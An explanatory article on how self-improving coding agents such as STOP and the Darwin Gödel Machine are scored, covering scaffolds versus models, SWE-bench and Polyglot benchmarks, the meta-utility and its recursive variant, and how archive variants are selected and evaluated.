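# How recent self-improving coding agents define and measure their own improvement

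## What a self-improving coding agent changes, and what there is to measure

A coding agent uses a large language model to do programming work. Given a bug report and a code repository, it finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the code and returns a modified version. A self-improving coding agent edits its own source code in the same way, and an automatic rule keeps or discards each new version based on how well it performs on a set of programming tasks. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 rewrite a short program that calls GPT-4 to improve other programs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had a complete coding agent that could work on large repositories rewrite itself over 80 rounds, and its score on a standard set of bug-fixing tasks rose from 20% to 50%.

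### Model and scaffold

An agent has two parts, a model and a scaffold. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model: the prompts, the tools the model can call, the control flow that determines what happens after each reply, and any memory carried between steps. Some writers call the scaffold a "harness", as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field.

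In both STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model's weights stay fixed and only the scaffold changes. Zelikman and colleagues therefore say that STOP falls short of full recursive self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining the Darwin Gödel Machine's model to future work because it would take too much computation.

Still, a lot can depend on the scaffold. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the share of 300 bug-fixing tasks GPT-4 solved ranged from 2.7%, with an early scaffold that just retrieved files and pasted them into the prompt, to 28.3%, with a later one called CodeR.

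One edit from the Darwin Gödel Machine illustrates a scaffold change. The first agent had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could only change an existing file by overwriting all of it with new text. To change one line of a 2,000-line file, the model had to write out all 2,000 lines, and it could introduce errors in the others. A later variant (one version of the scaffold) replaced this command with `str_replace`, which takes an old string and a new one. If the old string occurs exactly once in the file, the program replaces it with the new string. Otherwise, the program leaves the file unchanged and returns an error message, so the model can try again with a longer excerpt.

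The agent used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before and after. The only changes were a few dozen lines of Python and a new description of the tool for the model to read.

An edit of this kind and the agent's everyday work are both patches to code. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by what persists. An agent that repairs a bug in Django, a Python framework for websites, has changed itself only if some part of the agent is different afterwards and later tasks use the difference. Passing tests on the Django patch are therefore evidence about the patch, but little evidence about whether the agent has improved.

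### The loop, and the proof it does without

The common procedure is to propose a change to the scaffold, run the new version on some tasks, score it, then keep it, drop it or branch from it. One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine goes as follows.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, its stored collection of earlier variants.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code along with the log of a task that the parent failed. It writes up one proposed improvement in the form of a GitHub issue, the kind of ticket in which users of a software project report bugs and request features.
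3. The parent treats this ticket as a programming task and carries it out on its own code. The result is a new variant.
4. The new variant attempts a set of benchmark tasks, and the share it solves becomes its score.
5. If the variant runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive and may become a parent later, even if it scored below its own parent.

A full run on the bug-fixing tasks took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. STOP is much smaller and has no branching. In each round, the current program receives its own source code and returns a better version, which replaces it. The program judges each version by the average score of the solutions that version produces.

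A self-improving coding agent can change less of its system than the name suggests. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent cannot change the rules for choosing parents, the rules for admitting variants to the archive, or the step that uses o1 to choose what to work on.

The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can produce such proofs for realistic systems, so they test rewrites on a benchmark instead. Zelikman and colleagues do not attempt proofs either. But a benchmark result covers only the tasks in the benchmark, and it is noisy, because the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

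### The benchmarks

Here, a benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic grading. Most results on self-improving agents come from versions of SWE-bench and from Polyglot.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from the history of 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are code changes proposed to a project, and kept the 2,294 that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that made at least one failing test pass. Each became a task. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass and are rerun to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The repositories average 438,000 lines of code, while the human fixes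 average about 33 lines in one or two files.

Jimenez and colleagues also released SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, which was used for the GPT-4 figures above. SWE-bench Verified followed in 2024, after some of the original tasks had proved close to impossible. OpenAI and 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people judging each one. They removed tasks with vague descriptions or with tests that would reject valid solutions, and the final set has 500 tasks. The developers estimated that 196 of these would take an engineer less than 15 minutes and that 45 would take more than an hour. Zhang and colleagues use "SWE-bench" to mean Verified, and they used at most 200 of its tasks to save money.

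*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has longer tasks, with human solutions that average 107 lines over four files. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories in several programming languages. Of these, 731 are public, and 858 are kept private so that a later check can reveal whether developers have tuned their systems to the public ones. The other 276 come from startups' private code, and only the results on them are public. Both Verified and Pro have serious known flaws. OpenAI explains why it stopped reporting Verified scores in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken.

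Polyglot consists of 225 of the hardest exercises from Exercism, a website that teaches programming, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*. The exercises are in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Unit tests check the answers here too, but an exercise mostly calls for writing a solution from scratch in one file, so the agent searches through much less of other people's code.

On all of these, "percent solved" is the share of attempted tasks for which every required test passes. A patch that fixes the issue but breaks one unrelated function scores zero. The percentage means little without the name of the task set. For example, Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks in Pro but 15.7% of the startup tasks.

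Zhang and colleagues allow one attempt per task (pass@1), and the agent never sees the results of the hidden tests. The public Polyglot leaderboard allows two attempts, and the model sees the test errors from a failed first attempt before it tries again. Scores from the two set-ups are therefore not comparable.

One attempt can nevertheless contain several tries. On the way to its best SWE-bench variant, the Darwin Gödel Machine added a check for patches that are empty or change only test files. When the check finds one, the scaffold resets the repository and has the model start again, up to three tries in all. This counts as one attempt because the scaffold uses no information from the hidden tests. It may well use more computation than a single try, which the percentage does not show.

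### Three things "it improved itself" can mean

Suppose that the last variant in a run scores well above the first. Someone who says that the agent improved itself may be making any of three claims:

1. It scores higher on the selection tasks, meaning the tasks whose results steered the search or picked the final variant.
2. It codes better in general, including on tasks that played no part in the search.
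3. It has become better at improving itself, so that it now produces better successors than the original agent would have.

None of these guarantees the next. A hint in the prompt about how Django organises its tests could raise the score on Django tasks but not help with any other project. A retry after an empty patch could help with bug reports from any project without making the agent better at designing new tools for itself.

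The claim about selection tasks is the easiest to support. It requires running the first and final variants on the same tasks, with the same model and the same limits on time and attempts. Ideally this is a fresh run, because the final variant was selected for having the highest score among dozens, and when scores are noisy, the highest is usually partly due to luck. The rise from 20% to 50% supports this kind of claim, since results on those 200 tasks also helped to rank the leading variants.

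Evidence that an agent has become better at coding in general has to come from held-out tasks, meaning tasks whose results had no influence on the search. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy of the old one under matched conditions, and reporting losses and resources used as well as gains. Otherwise extra attempts, extra computation or familiarity with the test can be mistaken for skill. The variety of the held-out tasks also matters. The 200 SWE-bench tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment come from only three projects, with 153 from Django alone, so even a very reliable gain on them would not show how well the agent does on a Java program.

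The Polyglot results show how much the measured gain can differ between the two claims. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On all 225 tasks, which include those 50, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the smaller set was probably not much easier. Most of the gain carried over to the full benchmark, but it was about 45% larger on the tasks used for selection.

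Testing whether an agent has become better at improving itself requires scoring it by the variants it produces. The most direct test would give the original agent and a late variant the same scaffold to modify and the same budget, then compare the modified scaffolds on held-out tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, with a control run in which the original agent made all the modifications. The best variant from the control run solved 39.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and 28.0% of the Polyglot tasks, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% when each variant modified itself. These results support the claim that the agent became better at improving itself, though the self-modifying run also spent about twice as much on SWE-bench as the control did.

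However, Zhang and colleagues mostly assume that a higher coding score indicates a greater ability to self-improve, because modifying one's own code is itself a coding task. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a program that gets better at improving solutions to other tasks does not necessarily get better at improving itself. The assumption is most plausible for writing code, since an agent that cannot edit files reliably will not edit its own files reliably either. It is much less plausible for choosing what to change, because a benchmark task comes with a description of the problem, whereas a self-improving agent first has to work out what its problem is. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 does this in every round.

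## Scoring an improver by the solutions it produces

STOP measures a program by the average score of the solutions it produces, because there is no list of right answers to check it against. Zelikman and colleagues build this average from definitions of a utility, a task and an improver.

### Utilities, tasks and improvers

A utility u consists of a function that takes a solution as text and returns a number within fixed bounds, and a description of that function, which may be its source code. For a sorting program, the function might run the program on 100 lists and return the share it sorts correctly within a second.

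The improver calls the function to score a candidate solution, and it pastes the description into the prompt to give the language model a goal. The description also gives the limits, such as how long a solution may run. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced the source code with a description in plain English, GPT-4 produced non-trivial improvements less often.

A task is a pair (u, s), where s is a starting solution. An improver I is a program that takes both, along with access to a language model L, and returns a new solution:

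s′ = I(u, s, L)

Ideally, u(s′) is much higher than u(s), but the definition doesn't require it. A program that returns s unchanged still counts as an improver, and so does one that makes every solution worse.

The first improver in STOP, called the seed, is about 20 lines of Python. The version Zelikman and colleagues print puts the starting solution and a description of the utility function into a prompt that asks for an improved version. It requests several replies at once, extracts the code from each, scores every candidate with the utility function, and returns the one with the highest score. The seed compares the new candidates only with each other, so it returns one of them even if they are all worse than the starting solution.

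### The meta-utility

An improver that does well on one task may do badly on another. Zelikman and colleagues therefore assume a task distribution 𝒟, the population of problems on which people will eventually use the improver. The quantity they would like to maximise is the expected utility:

ū(I) = E[u(I(u, s, L))], where (u, s) is a random task from 𝒟

To estimate an improver's expected score, one would draw a task at random, run the improver on it once, score the result, repeat this many times, and average the scores. The average accounts for randomness in both the choice of task and the language model's replies.

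In practice there is only a finite set of tasks to work with, D. The meta-utility is the average over that set:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

Here |D| is the number of tasks. The meta-utility is a proxy for the expected utility, and Zelikman and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the two.

As a made-up example, suppose D contains three tasks with utilities between 0 and 1, and there are two candidate improvers, A and B.

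| Task | Starting solution | Solution from A | Solution from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Text compression | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Scheduling | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Improver B has a higher meta-utility than improver A (0.60 versus 0.55), even though A does better on two of the three tasks and B achieves nothing on text compression. The meta-utility averages final scores rather than gains, but both improvers start from the same solutions, so averaging gains would give the same ranking.

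The ranking depends on how the utilities are scaled. If the route-planning utility ran from 0 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1, every solution would be as good as before, but A would average 0.45 and B about 0.44. Whoever writes the utilities also decides, perhaps without meaning to, how much each task counts.

### Running the improver on its own code

The meta-utility takes the text of a program and returns a number, which makes it a utility like any other. So (û, I) is a task too, one in which the solution to improve is the improver's own source code. Algorithm 1, the core of STOP, repeats this task:

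1. Start with the seed improver I₀, a language model L, a set of tasks D and a number of rounds T.
2. In round t, run the current improver on its own source code, with û as the utility: Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).
3. After T rounds, return I_T.

In the formula, the improver Iₜ₋₁ is both the program that runs (outside the brackets) and the text it rewrites (inside them).

In the first round, the seed puts its own source code into the prompt, together with the description of û. GPT-4 replies with several rewritten improvers. û scores each one by running it on the tasks in D, which requires further calls to GPT-4, and averaging the utilities of the resulting solutions. The seed returns the rewrite with the highest average, which becomes I₁. If A and B from the table were the only two rewrites, I₁ would be B. In the second round, I₁ does the same job, using whatever search procedure GPT-4 wrote into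 it.

GPT-4 rewrites the improver without access to the tasks in D. The description of û shows only that it is an average over some tasks, and the prompt has placeholders for a task and its solution. GPT-4 therefore can't deliberately write a hint about a particular task into the improver. The search can still select a rewrite that happens to suit the tasks in D, because rewrites are scored on those tasks.

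Scoring improvers this way takes many calls to the model. In one version of the description that Zelikman and colleagues give GPT-4, scoring a candidate improver once means running it five times, with up to six model calls per run and up to six replies per call. One score can therefore take up to 180 replies, and the improver is allowed up to 37 scores. In the main experiment, each round of each run took about 3,000 GPT-4 calls. Zelikman and colleagues consider this one-time use of compute worthwhile if people then use the finished improver on many tasks.

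### The parity experiment

The main experiment uses a single task, learning parity with noise. Each problem has a hidden subset of the positions in a ten-bit string. A string's label is 1 if it has an odd number of ones at the hidden positions, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 9, the string 0110100110 has three ones there, so its label is 1. A solution is a program that receives 100 labelled strings, about 5% of them mislabelled, and predicts the true labels of 20 new strings. Random guessing gets about half of the new labels right.

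If all the labels were correct, a program could find the hidden subset by Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations. Researchers conjecture that wrong labels make the problem intractable for long strings. With ten-bit strings, however, a program can check all 1,024 possible subsets against the labelled strings, so scores close to 100% should be possible. Zelikman and colleagues chose the task because it is difficult and quick to test, and because solutions to better-known problems are easier to find online.

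The utility is a solution's average accuracy on 20 separately generated problems, each with its own hidden subset. (An earlier accuracy formula had a flaw that let some programs score above 100%.) The set D consists of five identical copies of this task, so the meta-utility in this experiment averages over five attempts at it. This makes sense because GPT-4 replies differently each time, and one attempt would be a poor guide to the improver's quality.

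For the reported results, Zelikman and colleagues scored each round's improver on 50 new problems of the same type as those used in the search. This tests whether the improver's score during the search was due to luck with particular hidden subsets, but it gives little evidence about other kinds of programming.

STOP reports five runs with GPT-4. The seed improver scored about 61%, and the average score across the runs rose during the first three rounds. One of the resulting improvers also beat the seed on five other tasks. The average fell when either of two weaker models replaced GPT-4.

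For reference they also tested two simple improvers that nobody had improved by this method, over ten runs:

- One asks the model for a single improved solution and returns it without scoring it. It averaged 57.7% (with a standard error of 3.0 points) when it ran without an error, and 49.6% with errors included, which is about what guessing would achieve.
- The other is greedy. It makes as many attempts as it can at once, keeps the best, starts again from there, and continues until its budget runs out. It averaged 64.2%, with a standard error of 0.9 points.

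The greedy improver is probably a fairer comparison for a self-improved one than the seed is. The seed sends one batch of prompts and stops, even if its budget would allow more, so a rewritten improver can beat it simply by using the rest of the budget. The greedy improver uses the rest and scores about three points more than the seed without any self-improvement. A self-improved program would have to score clearly above 64% to provide evidence that GPT-4 had found a better way to search.

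Zelikman and colleagues print one self-improved improver from a run of ten rounds, and it shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. The improver keeps a list of its three best solutions and alternates between cautious and adventurous sampling. It also lowers the temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are, as its budget runs down, and it stops early if it makes no progress. The first rewrite made the temperature depend on the number of calls, the second added early stopping, and the alternation in sampling came only in the seventh round.

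In the printed code, the program never builds on its three best solutions, although this description suggests that it does. It writes the prompt once, before the search starts, with the original solution in it. It stores better solutions as it finds them but never shows them to the model. Any advantage over the seed must therefore come from its other features: it can take many more samples, it varies the temperature, and it returns the original solution if nothing beats it. These may well be useful, but one could not tell from the meta-utility alone that the most sophisticated part of the program doesn't work as intended.

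### Why a run can get worse

The rise in the parity experiment is an average over five runs. A single run may not improve in every round, partly because noise can make a mediocre candidate score highest.

Another reason is that an improver can be good at the task and bad at rewriting itself. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed replacing strings at random, with a small probability per line. These replacements did little damage to a short solution to the parity task but tended to break the improver's longer code.

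STOP also has little protection against a bad round. Algorithm 1 does not compare the new improver with the previous one. The improver itself would have to include that check, and the seed does not. Since STOP keeps only one improver at a time, a poor I₂ then writes I₃, and the run can deteriorate further.

### Improving solutions and improving improvers

On the parity task, improvers from different rounds start from the same solution and have the same budget, so any difference in their scores comes from the improvers or from chance. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls this comparison a swap test. Among 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver, it finds only four with a swap test at a matched budget, including STOP. It classes STOP's result as mixed because self-improvement helped with GPT-4 but not with the weaker models.

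But the improvers in this test start from a solution to the parity task, so the test shows that later improvers are better at improving parity solutions. The loop relies on a different skill, improving improvers, which the meta-utility does not measure directly.

Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge this and defend their choice with two intuitions. An improver that is good at improving solutions is more likely to be a generally well-designed scaffold, and so to be good at improving itself. Choosing improvers by their results in a single round may also lead to better results over many rounds.

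The first intuition is plausible because rewriting an improver is also a programming task, but the two tasks differ in ways that weaken it. An improver's code is longer than a typical parity solution, as the GPT-3.5 example shows, and its score is noisier because each scoring uses new replies from the model. A search method that works well on short programs with fairly reliable scores may work badly on long programs with unreliable ones. The parity experiment provides little support for the second intuition because it never compares this way of choosing improvers with any other.

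The gain from each round does not show which improver is better. Suppose that I₀ raises the meta-utility from 0.61 to 0.70 in the first round and I₁ raises it from 0.70 to 0.73 in the second. I₁ could be worse than I₀ at rewriting improvers, or it could be better but have had less room for improvement because the code it started with was already quite good. Chen and colleagues prove that if each improver works only on its own code, no amount of data can separate these two explanations. Separating them requires giving different improvers the same code.

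*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a test of this kind. The original improver worked on one copy of a system and a rewritten improver worked on another, with the same budget. The original added 4.9 points on average and the rewritten one added 7.2. This is more direct evidence than the parity curve that the rewritten improver is better, although it comes from one system and one budget, and the 2.3-point difference could partly be chance. *Hyperagents* (2026) defines a separate measure, imp@k, for the ability to improve.

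### A utility that counts self-improvement

A swap test still measures only how well an improver's products perform tasks. Those products may also be better or worse at producing improvers, which matters too if the aim is recursive self-improvement.

An improver's ability to improve other improvers is hard to include in a score. We could call an improver good at this if it produces good improvers, but that definition covers only one step of improvement if "good" means good at tasks, and it is circular if "good" means good at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues note that the way around this circularity is not obvious, then propose one.

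Their proposal uses maximisers instead of improvers. A maximiser M takes a utility, but no starting solution, and returns a solution. The difference is mostly a matter of convenience, since a maximiser can act as an improver by ignoring the starting solution, and an improver can act as a maximiser if the utility comes with a starting solution. The counterpart of the meta-utility is ũ(M), the average score of the solutions that M produces for a set of task utilities.

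The new utility, u^λ, depends on a number λ between 0 and 1. To evaluate it for M:

1. Flip a coin that lands heads with probability λ.
2. If it lands heads, run M on the tasks, return the average score ũ(M), and stop.
3. If it lands tails, run M with u^λ itself as the utility, so that M writes a new maximiser. Then go back to the first step with the new maximiser in place of M.

u^λ(M) equals ũ(M) with probability λ and u^λ(M(u^λ)) with probability 1 − λ. The definition refers to itself, but like an ordinary recursive program, it has a case in which it stops. The recursion eventually reaches the first case, which returns a plain score on tasks.

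With λ = 1/2, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Flips | Probability | Which maximiser runs on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | λ = 1/2 | M |
| Tails, heads | λ(1 − λ) = 1/4 | M₁, written by M |
| Tails, tails, heads | λ(1 − λ)² = 1/8 | M₂, written by M₁ |
| Tails, tails, tails, heads | λ(1 − λ)³ = 1/16 | M₃, written by M₂ |

The probabilities continue to halve and add up to 1, so on average half of M's score comes from its own work on tasks, a quarter from the work of the maximiser it writes, and the remaining quarter from all later maximisers.

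This can reverse a ranking. Take A and B from the earlier example and treat them as maximisers, with average task scores of 0.55 and 0.60. Suppose that A writes a maximiser that scores 0.70, that this one writes a maximiser that scores 0.80, and that all later ones score 0.80 as well. B only ever writes maximisers as good as itself. The expected value of u^λ for A is then

1/2 × 0.55 + 1/4 × 0.70 + 1/4 × 0.80 = 0.65

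For B it is 0.60. The plain average prefers B, whereas u^λ prefers A because of what A leads to.

λ determines how much the score depends on later rounds of improvement. If λ is close to 1, u^λ is nearly the same as the plain average. If λ is 0.1, M's own performance on tasks gets only a tenth of the weight. Zelikman and colleagues leave the choice of λ open.

They also warn that if a maximiser returns an exact copy of itself when run with u^λ as its goal, this is no evidence that it is good, let alone the best possible version. A program that searches for the worst solution could reproduce itself just as well, because maximising and minimising are interchangeable in the framework apart from the choice of the seed.

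### What the recursive utility would cost

Zelikman and colleagues calculate that evaluating u^λ takes 1/λ maximiser runs on average, counting the final run on the tasks, which gives two runs for λ = 1/2. This figure includes only the runs in the main chain of coin flips. A maximiser that works like the seed also has to score its candidates. When its goal is u^λ, scoring each candidate starts a new series of coin flips, and the maximisers in that series have to score their own candidates too.

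A rough calculation shows how quickly this grows. Suppose that every maximiser scores b candidates whenever its goal is u^λ, and let C be the average number of maximiser runs that one evaluation takes. One run happens however the coin lands. After tails, there are b candidates to evaluate plus the new maximiser, and each of these costs C again. So:

C = 1 + (1 − λ)(b + 1)C

If b is 0, C = 1/λ, which agrees with Zelikman and colleagues. If λ is 1/2 and b is 1, the equation becomes C = 1 + C, which no finite number satisfies. With six candidates, the average is finite only if λ is greater than 6/7. But then more than 6/7 of the weight falls on M's own task score, and u^λ adds little to the plain average.

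In practice, a time limit would have to stop the process early. The theory of Zelikman and colleagues includes such a limit, and a program that exceeds it scores zero. With a low λ, many evaluations would probably end this way, so the score would partly reflect a maximiser's speed rather than the quality of its successors.

The coin flips also make the score noisy. In the example above, A gets 0.55 half the time and more than 0.60 the other half. With a single evaluation of each, B would therefore score higher half the time, even if the task scores were stable. Reliably showing that A is better would take many evaluations, each with its own chain of runs.

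Zelikman and colleagues write that a utility covering both self-improvement and task performance would take more resources to evaluate. All their experiments use the meta-utility û.

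## Scoring and selecting variants in an archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026) uses a simpler score than STOP. Each variant attempts benchmark tasks itself, and its score, α, is the share it solves. A bigger difference is that STOP replaces the old improver with the new one even if the new one is worse, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine stores every working variant and its score in an archive and can return to any of them later.

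A variant counts as working if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new variants (41 of 80) passed this test, and the system discarded the rest. Working variants with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and Zhang and colleagues report the highest-scoring variant as the result of the run.

### Choosing a parent

Each round starts with a weighted lottery among all the variants in the archive that score below 100%. The weight of a variant is the product of two numbers, s and h. The number s depends on the score α:

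s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5)))

Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x. As the score goes up, s rises along an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1, and it equals 0.5 at a score of 50%. The number h depends on n, which counts the variant's children that can edit code:

h = 1 / (1 + n)

A variant's probability of becoming a parent is its own s × h divided by the sum of s × h over all the variants in the lottery. Suppose there are three of them:

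| Variant | Score α | Working children n | s | h | s × h | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 | 77% |
| Q | 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 15% |
| R | 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 7% |

P and Q have the same score, but P is five times as likely to become a parent because it has no children yet. R has a small chance despite its poor score. Such chances add up in a large archive. Ten variants like R would have a combined weight of 0.47, almost as much as P's.

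Zhang and colleagues describe the probability as roughly proportional to the score, but it rises much more steeply than that over the range their runs covered. A score of 50% is 2.5 times a score of 20%, but the corresponding s is more than ten times as large. Above 50% the curve flattens. Scores of 80% and 90% give s values of 0.95 and 0.98, so the rule would hardly favour the better variant, and the choice would depend almost entirely on n. Reusing the rule with a much stronger model would probably require a different midpoint.

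The factor h often gives a new variant an advantage over its parent. If a parent scores 40% and its one working child scores 35%, the parent's weight is 0.27 × 1/2, or about 0.13, while the child's is 0.18. The child is therefore more likely to be the next parent even though it scored worse, which gives an early chance to see whether the change leads to better variants.

But h depends only on how many working children a variant has, so four excellent children reduce its chances of selection as much as four poor ones. Broken children don't count, so a variant whose children are all broken keeps its full weight. The rule therefore relies on α rather than on the quality of a variant's children, which is the most direct evidence of how well the variant modifies code.

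The system draws two parents at a time in the SWE-bench run and four at a time in the Polyglot run, and works on them in parallel. If it draws the same variant twice, that variant produces two children.

### From a failed task to a new variant

After drawing a parent, the system uses o1 to find something to improve. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because they found it reasoned better than the other models available to them. They see no fundamental obstacle to having the agent do this analysis itself.

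The prompt for o1 contains the parent's code and, for one failed task, the issue text, the log of the parent's work, the patch it submitted and the test results. It also includes the hidden tests, which the parent is never given. From this, o1 summarises what went wrong, lists possible improvements, picks one, suggests how to implement it, and writes it up as a GitHub issue. The parent receives only the implementation suggestion and the new issue.

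The prompt to o1 specifies an improvement that would help with any repository, made where possible by changing existing tools rather than adding new ones. It also includes advice about scaffolds, such as that the workflow should not force the agent to use a particular tool, because the agent is already good at choosing the right one, and that loops without an exit condition can leave it stuck. Every round therefore includes some human knowledge about agent design that the search doesn't have to discover.

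The parent then implements the change in its own repository. In the code that Zhang and colleagues released, `coding_agent.py` contains the main part of the initial agent, and `DGM_outer.py` runs the loop around it.

Parent agents often write tests for their changes. For instance, the patch that introduced `str_replace` included tests for a string that doesn't occur in the file and for one that occurs several times. These tests check whether the new tool works as described, while the benchmark measures whether it helps the agent solve more tasks.

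### Testing a variant in stages

Running one variant on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so the system tests promising variants on more tasks than weak ones.

| Stage | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 tasks, all from Django | 10 tasks in six languages |
| 2 | 50 more tasks, 25 from Django and 25 from Sphinx | 50 tasks, if the variant solved more than 40% of the first 10 |
| 3 | 140 more tasks, 118 from Django and 22 from Astropy, if the variant scored above 40% on the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive | None |

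The first ten tasks mainly check that a variant can still edit code. To reach the last stage on SWE-bench, a variant has to solve more than 40% of the first 60 tasks, which means at least 25. Zhang and colleagues set this threshold after seeing how noisy the scores were in preliminary runs.

Noise in the scores affects which variants become parents. If a variant that would normally solve 40% of the tasks solves 45% through luck, its selection weight rises by about 40%. The extra 140 tasks reduce this problem for the leading variants, since a score on 200 tasks is usually closer to a variant's true level. But if a good variant misses the threshold because of bad luck on the first 60 tasks, the procedure has no step for retesting it. It stays in the archive with a score that is too low and can still become a parent, but with a smaller chance than its true level would give it.

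The larger set also has a different mix of tasks, so the scores used in the lottery come from different tests. Sphinx supplies 25 of the first 60 tasks (42%), but only 25 of all 200 (12.5%). A variant that solves half of the Django and Astropy tasks and 30% of the Sphinx tasks would solve 25 of the first 60 (41.7%), just enough to reach the last stage if it also ranks in the top two. On all 200 tasks, it would solve 95 (47.5%). Its score would rise by almost six points and its weight by more than 40%, although the variant hasn't changed. If the Sphinx tasks were the easier ones, its score would fall instead.

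On Polyglot, the weak point is the step from 10 tasks to 50, which requires a variant to solve at least five of the first ten. If those ten are of average difficulty, a variant with a 38% chance of solving each, the same rate as the best variant of the whole run, would pass only about one time in three. The ten tasks may be easier than average, but a threshold this close to what the best variants can do probably stopped some good ones early, based on a score that changes by ten points with each task.

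### What the runs produced

Over the 80 iterations of each run, the best score in the archive rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. On the 50 Polyglot tasks, it rose from 14.0% (7 tasks) to 38.0% (19 tasks).

As of April 2025, the best open-source agent whose SWE-bench results the SWE-bench team had reproduced was OpenHands + CodeAct v2.1, a human-designed agent that used the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks, so the search did about as well as human designers had with this model. The search started from a deliberately simple agent, which left many basic improvements to make, such as editing part of a file.

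Six patches lead from the initial agent to the best SWE-bench variant. They include the retry after an empty patch, the `str_replace` command and an option to view selected lines of a file. The other three deal with longer or harder tasks:

- When a conversation becomes too long for the model, the scaffold now asks the model to summarise everything except the last two messages, and then carries on. The initial agent stopped with an error.
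- The scaffold collects up to three candidate patches for a task and runs the repository's existing tests on each of them. A model then compares the candidates and picks one.
- Before each new attempt, the scaffold shows the model its earlier patches and their test results. It now picks the patch with the best test result, and asks a model to choose only if there is a tie.

The last of these patches builds directly on the one before it, since a scaffold that produced only one candidate would have no earlier ones to show. The archive should make this sort of accumulation possible.

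The best Polyglot variant has a similar feature. It makes up to three attempts at an exercise, runs tests after each one, and gives the model a summary of the failures before it tries again. Its editing tool also has a flaw. A later patch changed the insert command to place text after the given line, but the command rejects line numbers below 1, so it can no longer insert text at the top of a file. The variant can work around this with its other editing commands, and it still had the highest score in the run. A benchmark score applies to the whole scaffold, so a variant can keep a faulty part if the other parts make up for it.

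Two attempts at the same idea can also turn out very differently. Variants 6 and 24 in the SWE-bench run were both meant to let the agent edit part of a file. Variant 24 introduced `str_replace`, while variant 6 kept the old command and added separate modes for editing lines and pieces of text. Variant 6's text mode replaces every occurrence of a string, including any the model may not have meant to change. A safety check also rejects edits that change the first or last three lines of the file too much, which could block ordinary edits such as adding several imports at the top.

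Variant 6 scored 23.3% and variant 24 scored 40.5%. Zhang and colleagues think this shows the value of a search that can try the same idea more than once, but I would not attribute the whole 17-point gap to the difference between the two tools.

Variant 24 had inherited at least one other improvement, since its patch starts from an editing tool that could already show selected lines, while the patch for variant 6 starts from the original tool. The scores also seem to come from different task sets, since 23.3% matches 14 of 60 tasks and 40.5% matches 81 of 200.

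Variant 24 had many descendants, including the best variant of the run. Two of the best variant's ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded both, along with all their descendants. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary from the company where several of the researchers work, describes such lower-scoring ancestors as essential to some of the later breakthroughs.

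The two variants may not have been worse than their parents. On 60 tasks, failing one more than the parent produces a dip, and the same variant's score could easily change by that much on a second run. The archive helps in either case, because it keeps changes that do harm at first but become useful in combination with a later one, as well as good changes that scored badly by chance. The dips alone cannot show which happened. Control runs that always built on the latest variant, or always on the best one, ended with lower scores.

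### A better score as a sign of a better self-modifier

Weighted random selection gives high-scoring variants more children. This makes sense as a way to improve the agent only if variants that solve more benchmark tasks also tend to be better at modifying themselves. Zhang and colleagues expect this to be true because self-modification is itself a coding task. They call it a key assumption in their introduction and in their discussion of limitations.

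The assumption holds only if a higher benchmark score reflects better coding in general, and better coding in general makes the agent better at changing its own code. The system's design gives some support to the second condition. In the printed code, the same function handles benchmark tasks and self-modification, so a variant that gains a better editing tool for Django bugs also has that tool when it edits itself.

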